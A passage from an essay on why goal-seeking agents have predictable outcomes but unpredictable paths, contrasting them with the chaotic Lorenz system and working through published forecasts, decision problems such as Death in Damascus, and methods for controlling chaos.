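The best-known argument that agents have predictable outcomes and unpredictable paths comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences) asks what it means for a weak player to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better at chess than some other grandmaster. The weak player would guess the same next move for either of them, the one that looks best to the weak player. The belief affects only the forecast of the result, in which the weak player gives a high probability to the large class of final positions where Kasparov has won.

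Suppose, for illustration, that a spectator has a 60 per cent chance of guessing each of Kasparov's moves. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is then 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. Yet the same spectator might reasonably be 95 per cent sure that Kasparov will win.

In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict the turn at any junction but is confident of arriving, because the friend wants to get there and can find the way. The visitor would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different district.

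A goal-seeking agent resembles the Lorenz system in three respects. First, many starting points lead to the same small set of states, so a forecaster can predict the outcome without knowing where the system began. Second, both recover from disturbances. The fluid returns to its attractor after a push, and the driver finds another route if the police close a road. Third, forecasts of either outcome can be tested, since most conceivable states would prove them wrong. If goal-seeking is a kind of attraction, predicting a win without the moves is no more mysterious than predicting the attractor without the path.

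### Two different reasons for uncertainty

However, the forecasters fail to predict the path for different reasons. Someone forecasting the Lorenz system can know its equations perfectly and still fail, because a small error in measuring the starting state grows. A spectator at a chess game sees the whole board without error, but cannot predict the next move because finding it takes more skill than they have. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

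The way to improve the predictions therefore differs in each case. The chess spectator could guess more of the moves with more skill or a better computer. The visitor in the car needs only a map and some knowledge of the traffic. In the Lorenz system, a forecaster who has the equations gains nothing from extra skill, and better instruments extend the forecast horizon only slightly. In very simple games, where everyone knows the best play, a skilled agent's moves are as predictable as the result.

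The two kinds of uncertainty also change differently over time. A forecast for the Lorenz system is excellent for the next loop and gets worse with each loop after that, until only the long-run proportions are predictable. The visitor, by contrast, is unsure of the next turn but almost certain where the car will be in an hour.

Arbital uses an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, to show that unpredictability due to skill differs from randomness. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a spectator would give to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. The spectator is then equally unsure of either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that the spectator missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

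The spectator's forecast of the result therefore depends on a belief about what Deep Blue is trying to do and how well it does it, which the move-by-move probabilities do not contain. The Lorenz system has no counterpart to this belief, since the same three equations determine both the path and the averages. When the path changes wings unexpectedly, the forecaster learns only that the starting state was measured imperfectly, and has no reason to revise the long-run average of z.

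### Agents whose errors grow too

Error growth can also make an agent's path unpredictable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran AI coding agents on 500 programming problems, ten times in each of 12 set-ups, or 60,000 runs in all. In half the set-ups, they set the models to always choose the most likely next piece of text. This should have made repeated runs identical, but rounding and the way computers divide up the work still caused small differences. Two runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of their length.

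In one case, the two runs had identical text for the first 93 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Then the model planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other, which led to different first commands. In the first run, the model put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it looked more widely and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues call this a butterfly effect.

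The overall success rate was much steadier than the individual runs. Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten rates differed by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This resembles the Lorenz system's stable averages, but the outcome of a single problem was often uncertain, as two of the agents show:

| Agent | Average success rate | Solved at least once in five attempts | Solved in all five attempts |
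|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The number of problems the stronger agent solved every time was about three quarters of the number it solved on average. For the weaker agent, it was less than half. So an agent's outcome is predictable only to the extent that the agent can correct its own mistakes. Unlike the Lorenz system, which returns to its attractor from every starting point, an agent may never reach its goal.

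### A region to wander in and a game that ends

A strange attractor also differs from a won game. Once Kasparov has won, nothing more happens on the board, but the Lorenz system keeps moving through the whole of its attractor. Knowing that the system is on the attractor therefore doesn't tell us which way the fluid is circulating.

In this respect the game is more like the damped pendulum, which also comes to rest, although the pendulum's path is easy to predict. A flock that a shepherd keeps in one valley all summer would be a closer counterpart to the Lorenz system. A forecaster can say that the sheep will be in the valley next month, and perhaps how much time they will spend by the stream, but not where they will be at noon on a given day. Unlike the fluid, the shepherd could hear the forecast and take the flock elsewhere.

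## Where the attractor comparison fails: steering away from a forecast

Shepherds can react to a forecast of where their flock will be, but the equations for the fluid in the Lorenz system do not include a forecast. The comparison between goal-seeking agents and chaotic attractors therefore fails once a forecast becomes public.

### Putting the forecast into the equation

Let x be the state of a system, x′ its rate of change and P a forecast of what it will do. An isolated system obeys

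x′ = F(x)

so its course from a given starting state is the same whatever P is. A system that takes in the forecast obeys

x′ = F(x, P)

and the same starting state can lead to different outcomes. The outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes P is R(P), the response function. For an isolated system, R is a flat line.

Three simple systems show the difference. Each has one attractor, the value of x at which the rate of change is zero.

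| Equation | Where x settles | Correct public forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = 7 − x | 7 | 7 |
| x′ = P − x | P | Every number |
| x′ = (12 − P/2) − x | 12 − P/2 | 8 |

In the second and third systems, the forecast moves the attractor. The third behaves like the wheat market where farmers plant less when they expect a low price.

None of these systems chooses anything. An optimizer has several actions available and obeys

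x′ = F(x, a)

where a is the action that it expects to have the best result, given x and P. The forecast affects its course only by changing which action looks best. An optimizer may therefore ignore one forecast and react strongly to another, depending on what it stands to gain or lose.

### A courier and an ambusher

Suppose a courier gains 10 for reaching depot T and 6 for reaching depot U, and loses 100 if caught. A north road and a south road lead to T, and the courier loses 1 by taking the south road, which is slower. If nobody interferes, the courier takes the north road to T. A forecaster who keeps the prediction private can correctly predict both the path and the outcome.

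Now suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast, an ambusher reads it and lies in wait accordingly, and the courier knows this. The table shows how much each choice is worth to the courier.

| Published forecast | Ambusher's position | North road to T | South road to T | Road to U | Courier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North road to T | On the north road | −100 | 9 | 6 | South road to T |
| Arrival at T | At depot T | −100 | −100 | 6 | Road to U |
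| Arrival at U | At depot U | 10 | 9 | −100 | North road to T |

The path forecast fails in both cases, but the outcome forecast fails only in the second. In the second case a forecast of U would also be wrong, so the newspaper cannot name any depot correctly. The ambusher makes the courier act as a contrary agent, although the courier has no wish to prove anyone wrong. As in the chase to Dover, only a forecast of the odds could stay correct.

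If there is no ambusher, or the ambusher does not read the newspaper, both forecasts can come true. The courier could still take the south road or go to U, but would be worse off for doing so.

Even a small chance of an ambush can make the courier change course. If the chance of an ambush on the north road is q, that road is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. The south road is worth 9, so the courier switches to it once q exceeds 1/110, or about 0.9 per cent. If the danger is at the depot instead, the alternative is U, worth only 6, so the courier gives up T once q exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6 per cent. It therefore takes four times as high a chance of ambush to make the courier abandon the forecast destination as to make it abandon the forecast road.

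This is another reason why an agent's outcome may be easier to predict than its path. An agent often has another road that is nearly as good, but less often another destination that is. When it does have such a destination, the outcome loses this advantage. For example, if U were worth 9.5, a 0.5% chance of an ambush on the north road or at T would be enough to send the courier to U.

### When an outcome forecast survives publication

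The example suggests a general rule. Let the value of each outcome be the most the agent can expect from pursuing it.

1. If nobody publishes a forecast, the agent pursues the outcome with the highest value. A private forecast of that outcome is correct.
2. If the forecaster publishes this forecast, some of the values may change. The agent then pursues whichever outcome has the highest value.
3. The forecast is therefore still correct if the same outcome comes first, and wrong if another has overtaken it.

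An outcome forecast that would be correct if kept private is still correct once published, as long as publishing it doesn't change the best outcome the agent can reach. This assumes that the agent knows which outcome is best and that no other reachable outcome is equally good.

Losing a path matters only if the remaining paths are so much worse that the agent now prefers another outcome. The ambush on the north road lowers the value of T from 10 to 9, which is still above U's value of 6, but the ambush at the depot lowers it to −100. Since T starts 4 above U, the forecast stays correct as long as publishing it lowers the value of T by less than 4.

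Publishing a forecast can change the values in several ways. Other people may react to the forecast, as the ambusher does. The agent may learn something from it, like a commuter who hears that the office will be closed. The agent may also care about the forecast itself, like Scriven's diner, who enjoys proving the forecaster wrong.

A forecast that would be wrong if kept private can be correct if published, provided that publishing it makes the forecast outcome the best one for the agent. For example, a depositor may have no reason to withdraw money from a sound bank until a newspaper forecasts a run. Any correct public forecast is a fixed point, because the outcome it predicts is the best one for the agent once the forecast is published.

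Vague forecasts are not always safer. The exact forecasts named the wrong depot, but the courier could learn from them where the ambusher would wait. If the newspaper prints only that the courier will reach one of the two depots, the ambusher has to guess where to wait, and the courier no longer knows which depot to avoid. If the ambusher tosses a coin, the courier has a 50 per cent chance of running into the ambush, and the vague forecast is wrong half the time.

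### The appointment in Samarra

Some old stories seem to break the rule, because a person in them fulfils a forecast by steering away from it. In W. Somerset Maugham's version of one such story, a merchant's servant sees Death make a threatening gesture at him in the market at Baghdad. He borrows the merchant's horse and flees to Samarra. When the merchant complains about the gesture, Death explains that it was a start of surprise at seeing the servant in Baghdad, because the two of them had an appointment that night in Samarra.

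The story contains two forecasts. The servant takes the gesture to mean that he will die in Baghdad, and he makes this forecast false by leaving. Death's forecast, that he will die in Samarra, stays private until he has gone, and it comes true because he reacts to the first one. If he had known about Samarra, he would have stayed in Baghdad, and Death's forecast would have been false too.

Samarra therefore only seemed to be the servant's best reachable outcome. To cover misinformed agents, the rule has to be that an outcome forecast survives if the option the agent judges best after publication leads to the forecast outcome. For a well-informed agent such as the courier, this rule gives the same answers as before.

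Death's surprise is hard to explain if Death would have found the servant that night wherever he was. On that reading, a forecast of his death would come true whatever he chose, and the ride to Samarra would have made no difference.

Sefaria's *Angel of Death (primary)* gives an older version from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic teaching. King Solomon sees that the Angel of Death is distressed and learns that the angel has orders to take two of the royal scribes. Solomon sends the scribes away to the district of Luz, where they die on arrival. The next day the angel is smiling, because Solomon sent them to the place where the angel was supposed to take them. Rabbi Yohanan concludes that a man's feet "lead him to the place where he is wanted".

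Solomon's story is a clearer case of a self-fulfilling forecast than Maugham's. The angel's distress suggests that the scribes would have lived if Solomon had done nothing. His attempt to rescue them was fatal because he knew whom the angel wanted but not where.

### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned the story into a decision problem now called *Death in Damascus*. Death meets a man in Damascus and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. He knows that Death works from an appointment book, filled in weeks ago using highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if the book lists the city where he will be. He does not know which city it lists for him.

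| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays in Damascus | Dies | Lives |
| Man goes to Aleppo | Lives | Dies |

Suppose the book is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever city people choose. The man then has a 99 per cent chance of dying whether he stays or leaves. Death's forecast is very likely to come true, because the book probably lists whichever city the man judges best. One of the two cities is still safe, but the man can't tell which, and an outcome counts as reachable here only if the agent can find the way to it. If Death read the entry aloud, the man could go to the other city.

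Philosophers disagree about how the man should reason. Under evidential decision theory, he judges each action by what it would indicate about the world. Choosing either city would indicate that the book names it, so he expects to die in both cases and picks the more comfortable city. Under causal decision theory, he judges each action by what it would cause. He cannot change the entry now, so he asks which city it probably names.

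Arbital's *Death in Damascus* applies a simple version of causal decision theory to the man's choice. If he normally has a 0.01 per cent chance of suddenly travelling to Aleppo, he concludes that the book almost certainly names Damascus, and flees. Arbital is right to object that he is relying on a false calculation, because the odds describe someone who has not yet decided to flee. If he updates them to reflect his decision, Aleppo looks dangerous and Damascus looks safe. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes this instability as a general fault of the traditional solutions.

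Tossing a coin to choose his city would help the man more than further thought. If nobody could have predicted how the coin would fall, the book is right only half the time, because Death's forecast depends on predicting how the man decides, and the toss now determines where he goes.

Logical decision theory, a third approach, starts from a different question, which is how Death decides whom to warn. In *Death in Damascus*, Arbital points out that Death cannot truthfully warn everyone regardless of how they would react. Some people would die in Damascus if they heard nothing, but would flee to Aleppo if warned, and no death is waiting for them there. Death would have to check what a warning would lead to before giving it. People fall into four types:

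| Without a warning | With a warning | Can Death's warning be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Dies | Yes |
| Dies | Lives | No |
| Lives | Dies | Yes |
| Lives | Lives | No |

A truthful Death can warn only people for whom the warning is a fixed point, meaning that it still comes true after they hear it. In the third row, the warning is self-fulfilling. Someone who would act the same with or without a warning cannot be in that row, so ignoring Death protects people from deaths the warning would cause, but not from deaths that would happen anyway.

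### One system made of agent and forecaster

The contrast between F(x) and F(x, P) depends on what the system includes. The courier, the ambusher and the newspaper can be treated as one system with joint state z. If nothing outside influences them, z obeys an equation of the first kind, z′ = H(z), and may have its own attractor.

Suppose the courier makes a delivery every day, and the newspaper always forecasts the depot that the courier reached the day before. If that was T, the ambusher waits at T and the courier goes to U. The next day the newspaper forecasts U, so the ambusher waits there and the courier goes to T. The courier therefore alternates between the depots. The newspaper is wrong every day, but an onlooker who notices the pattern can predict every delivery.

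The objection is correct, and it fits Flint's definition of an optimizing system, which treats a team of builders and their building site as one system. But the onlooker's forecast is right only while it stays private. If the onlooker publishes tomorrow's destination and the ambusher reads it, the pattern breaks, and only someone outside the larger system that now includes the onlooker can be sure of predicting what that system will do. Rummens and Cuypers's external predictor has the same advantage over one that must announce its forecast to a contrary box.

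The comparison with chaos still fails because a forecaster who announces where the courier will be has to include the announcement in the equations, which isn't necessary for the fluid in the Lorenz system. The failure does not come from any special kind of mathematics.

### Does a weather forecast disturb the weather?

Announcing a forecast aloud moves air. If tiny disturbances of the atmosphere grow, a radio presenter who forecasts rain might change the weather some weeks later. Strictly speaking, then, the equation for the weather also includes P.

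Lorenz considered such disturbances in a 1972 talk, whose title asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. If one flap can do this, he said, so can every other flap, and so can the activities of people. A flap can prevent a tornado as easily as cause one. Lorenz proposed that over the years tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

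Lorenz left open the question in his title, whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. The butterfly's influence might spread only through air that is already turbulent, and it might never cross the equator. No one could settle the question by disturbing the real atmosphere, because no one would know what the weather would have been otherwise.

If a spoken forecast changes the weather, it does so through its sound waves, regardless of what the words mean. If one presenter reads a forecast in English and another reads it in French, the sound waves differ, so the weather might eventually differ too. A bilingual farmer would react to both readings in the same way because they mean the same thing. A forecast of rain is no more likely to prevent rain than a song of the same length and loudness, whereas the courier avoids T because the forecast names T.

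### Steering a chaotic system

The same sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict makes them easy to steer. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, started from the fact that a chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. All of them are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from any that it comes close to. The method has four steps:

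1. Observe the system and identify some of its periodic orbits.
2. Choose the one that gives the best performance.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to it.
4. Slightly adjust something that can be set from outside, such as the heating of a fluid, so that the system moves back towards the chosen orbit. Repeat this whenever it drifts.

Lorenz's simplified rule for the maxima of z shows how little force is needed to steer the system. When a maximum M is exactly ⅔, the next one is 2 − 2M, which is also ⅔, and so is every maximum after that. But any deviation from ⅔ doubles with every loop. Suppose a controller can shift each new maximum by up to 0.01. If M is 0.003 above ⅔, the next maximum will be 0.006 below it, so the controller adds 0.006 to bring it back to ⅔. With the maxima held there, the fluid changes direction after every loop.

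The controller can do this only when M is within 0.005 of ⅔. Since the maxima are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this happens on average once in 100 loops. If the largest push were half as big, the average wait would be twice as long. Similarly, in a simulation by Ott and colleagues, the average wait grew as a power law as the largest push shrank. They also found that strong enough noise occasionally knocks the system off the chosen orbit, and the controller then has to wait again.

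They argue that chaos can even be an advantage to an engineer. Small adjustments can switch a chaotic system from one orbit to another, whereas they would only slightly change the motion of a system that already repeats itself. Experimenters soon used the method on a physical system whose equations they did not have, and switched it between two orbits at will.

A controller can use forecasts to steer a system more directly. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the Lorenz system on one wing of its attractor. Their controller received only noisy measurements, which it used to repeatedly make three forecasts about four loops ahead. If any of the three showed the system crossing to the other wing, the controller applied a series of small pushes, choosing their direction from the difference between that forecast and one that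 showed no crossing. Pushes less than 4 per cent as large as the typical measurement error kept the system on one wing throughout 39 of 40 simulations, each about 107 loops long.

Randomly chosen pushes did not work. Pushes ten times as large kept the system on one wing in only 21 of the 40 simulations. Forecasts less than about two and a half loops ahead rarely gave the controller enough time. The controller succeeded because it acted on the forecasts, whereas the air does not react to a weather presenter's forecast.

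A forecast of a crossing could therefore prevent that crossing, even though the system was chaotic. The fluid was still not an agent, because it was the controller that received the forecast, had a goal and chose the push. Like the snow leopard, which did not know that scientists expected it to die out, the fluid had no access to the forecast. If the controller is switched off, the same forecasts have no effect.

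A system combined with its controller can have a different attractor from the system alone. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which the controller kept the Lorenz system on one wing throughout a much longer simulation. When the controller used forecasts three time units ahead, the system settled into a periodic orbit with x between 6.5 and 10.5, close to the normally unstable steady circulation at about x = 8.5.

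A controller can also change where a system ends up. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) uses a version of the Lorenz system that is chaotic for a while and then almost always settles into steady rotation in one direction or the other. Small pushes at the maxima of the variable z kept it from settling. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a controller instead kept an eight-variable system close to its original attractor after a change in the system's settings that would have moved it to another one.

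Nobody can yet steer real weather away from a forecast. According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), published studies had tried the forecast-based methods only on toy models such as Lorenz's, not on realistic simulations of the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the weather as partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but notes that the controller would have to adjust the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew. Miyoshi and Sun write that cloud seeding works only in air that already holds more than enough moisture, and that it has had limited success.

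### A box that reacts without a destination

Something can react to a forecast without being an optimizer in any interesting sense. The contrary box reads the forecast and lights the other lamp, so the only goal we could attribute to it is a mismatch with the forecast. If we assigned it a payoff of 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the survival rule would give the right answer, because publishing either colour makes the other one best.

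Changing the consequences can change the courier's reaction to a forecast, but not the box's. The box would light the red lamp whenever someone entered "green", even if lighting it would set the building on fire. But if the ambusher at T merely took a toll of 3, T would still be worth 7, and the courier would go there despite the forecast.

Ismael stresses how ordinary the box is, with only two possible inputs and two possible responses, and notes that it reacts to a forecast only in the form it was built to accept. If someone shouts "green" across the room, it does nothing. It is an intermediate case between the air, which never responds to the meaning of a forecast, and a person, who can respond to the same meaning in many forms. The equation x′ = F(x, P) applies to all three, so it cannot identify an agent on its own.

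### Harari's two levels of chaos

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known version of the contrast between weather and people. His book *Sapiens*, as BusinessLive's *Rand's role as a risk barometer* (2018) recounts, distinguishes two kinds of chaotic system. A "level one" system, such as the weather, does not react to predictions about it, so forecasts gradually improve with better computer models. A "level two" system, such as history, does react, and Harari concludes that nobody can ever predict it accurately.

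The contrast is useful, but the name is misleading. Chaos means that small errors grow, and a system can react to forecasts without being chaotic:

| | Does not react to forecasts | Reacts to forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors do not grow | Damped pendulum | Contrary box |
| Small errors grow | Weather | Probably the stock market |

The two properties also call for different remedies. Better measurements and faster computers extend a weather forecast by a few days, but they don't help a forecaster who has to tell the contrary box which lamp it will light. AI Impacts makes a similar distinction about markets. They probably contain some chaos, but AI Impacts thinks it is better to model them as "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns in prices tend to disappear once people notice and respond to them.

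An older pair of terms separates the two ideas more clearly. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, asked whether the devil a scientist plays against is Manichaean, a force opposed to order, or Augustinian, the absence of order. A weather forecaster faces the Augustinian devil, while the courier's forecaster faces the Manichaean one.

A public forecast can be correct even when many people react to it, as the fixed-point theorem of 1954 shows. Harari's conclusion that reaction rules out accurate prediction is therefore wrong as a general claim. Shortform's *Chaotic System* illustrates level two chaos with an oil market where the price is 90 dollars today and a forecaster predicts 100 dollars for tomorrow. Traders buy oil at once, which raises today's price and changes tomorrow's.

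Suppose oil costs 90 today and would cost 100 tomorrow if nobody made a forecast, and that storing oil raises today's price by as much as it lowers tomorrow's. If a forecaster publishes 100, traders who believe it buy and store oil until today's price reaches 100, which lowers tomorrow's price to 90. If the forecaster publishes 95 instead, they store half as much, and the price is 95 on both days. The failure of the first forecast therefore doesn't show that every forecast must fail.

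Reacting to a forecast can even make an outcome more predictable. The uncontrolled Lorenz system crosses between its two wings so irregularly that nobody could predict which one it will be on 100 loops from now. In Miyoshi and Sun's simulations, a controller that reacted to forecasts made the wing almost certain. Similarly, if a trusted forecast of a bank run leads every depositor to withdraw, a run that might have been in doubt becomes certain.

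In Shortform's other example, Egypt's President Mubarak could have acted to prevent a revolution if someone had told him it was imminent. Under the survival rule, the forecast would have defeated itself if he had an effective way to prevent the revolution. Otherwise it could have stood, and if protesters had heard it too, it might have encouraged them and made the revolution more likely. Knowing that history reacts to forecasts is not enough to determine which of these would have happened.

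Harari makes a stronger argument in a text published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, where he argues that the better our forecasts are, the more reactions they provoke. People have more reason to act on a forecast if the forecaster has a good record. In the traffic example, the correct public forecast rose from 46 to 50 per cent when all the drivers, rather than half, believed the service. A forecaster who becomes more trusted therefore has to keep re-estimating the public's reaction, even if the drivers' preferences never change.

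In an interview with The Daily Beast, Harari said that he focuses on dangerous scenarios in the hope that people will act to prevent them. Someone with this aim needs a forecast that stops being true once people read it. The warning has to change what people judge to be their best option and, unlike the servant in Baghdad, they have to learn enough from it to find a safer one.
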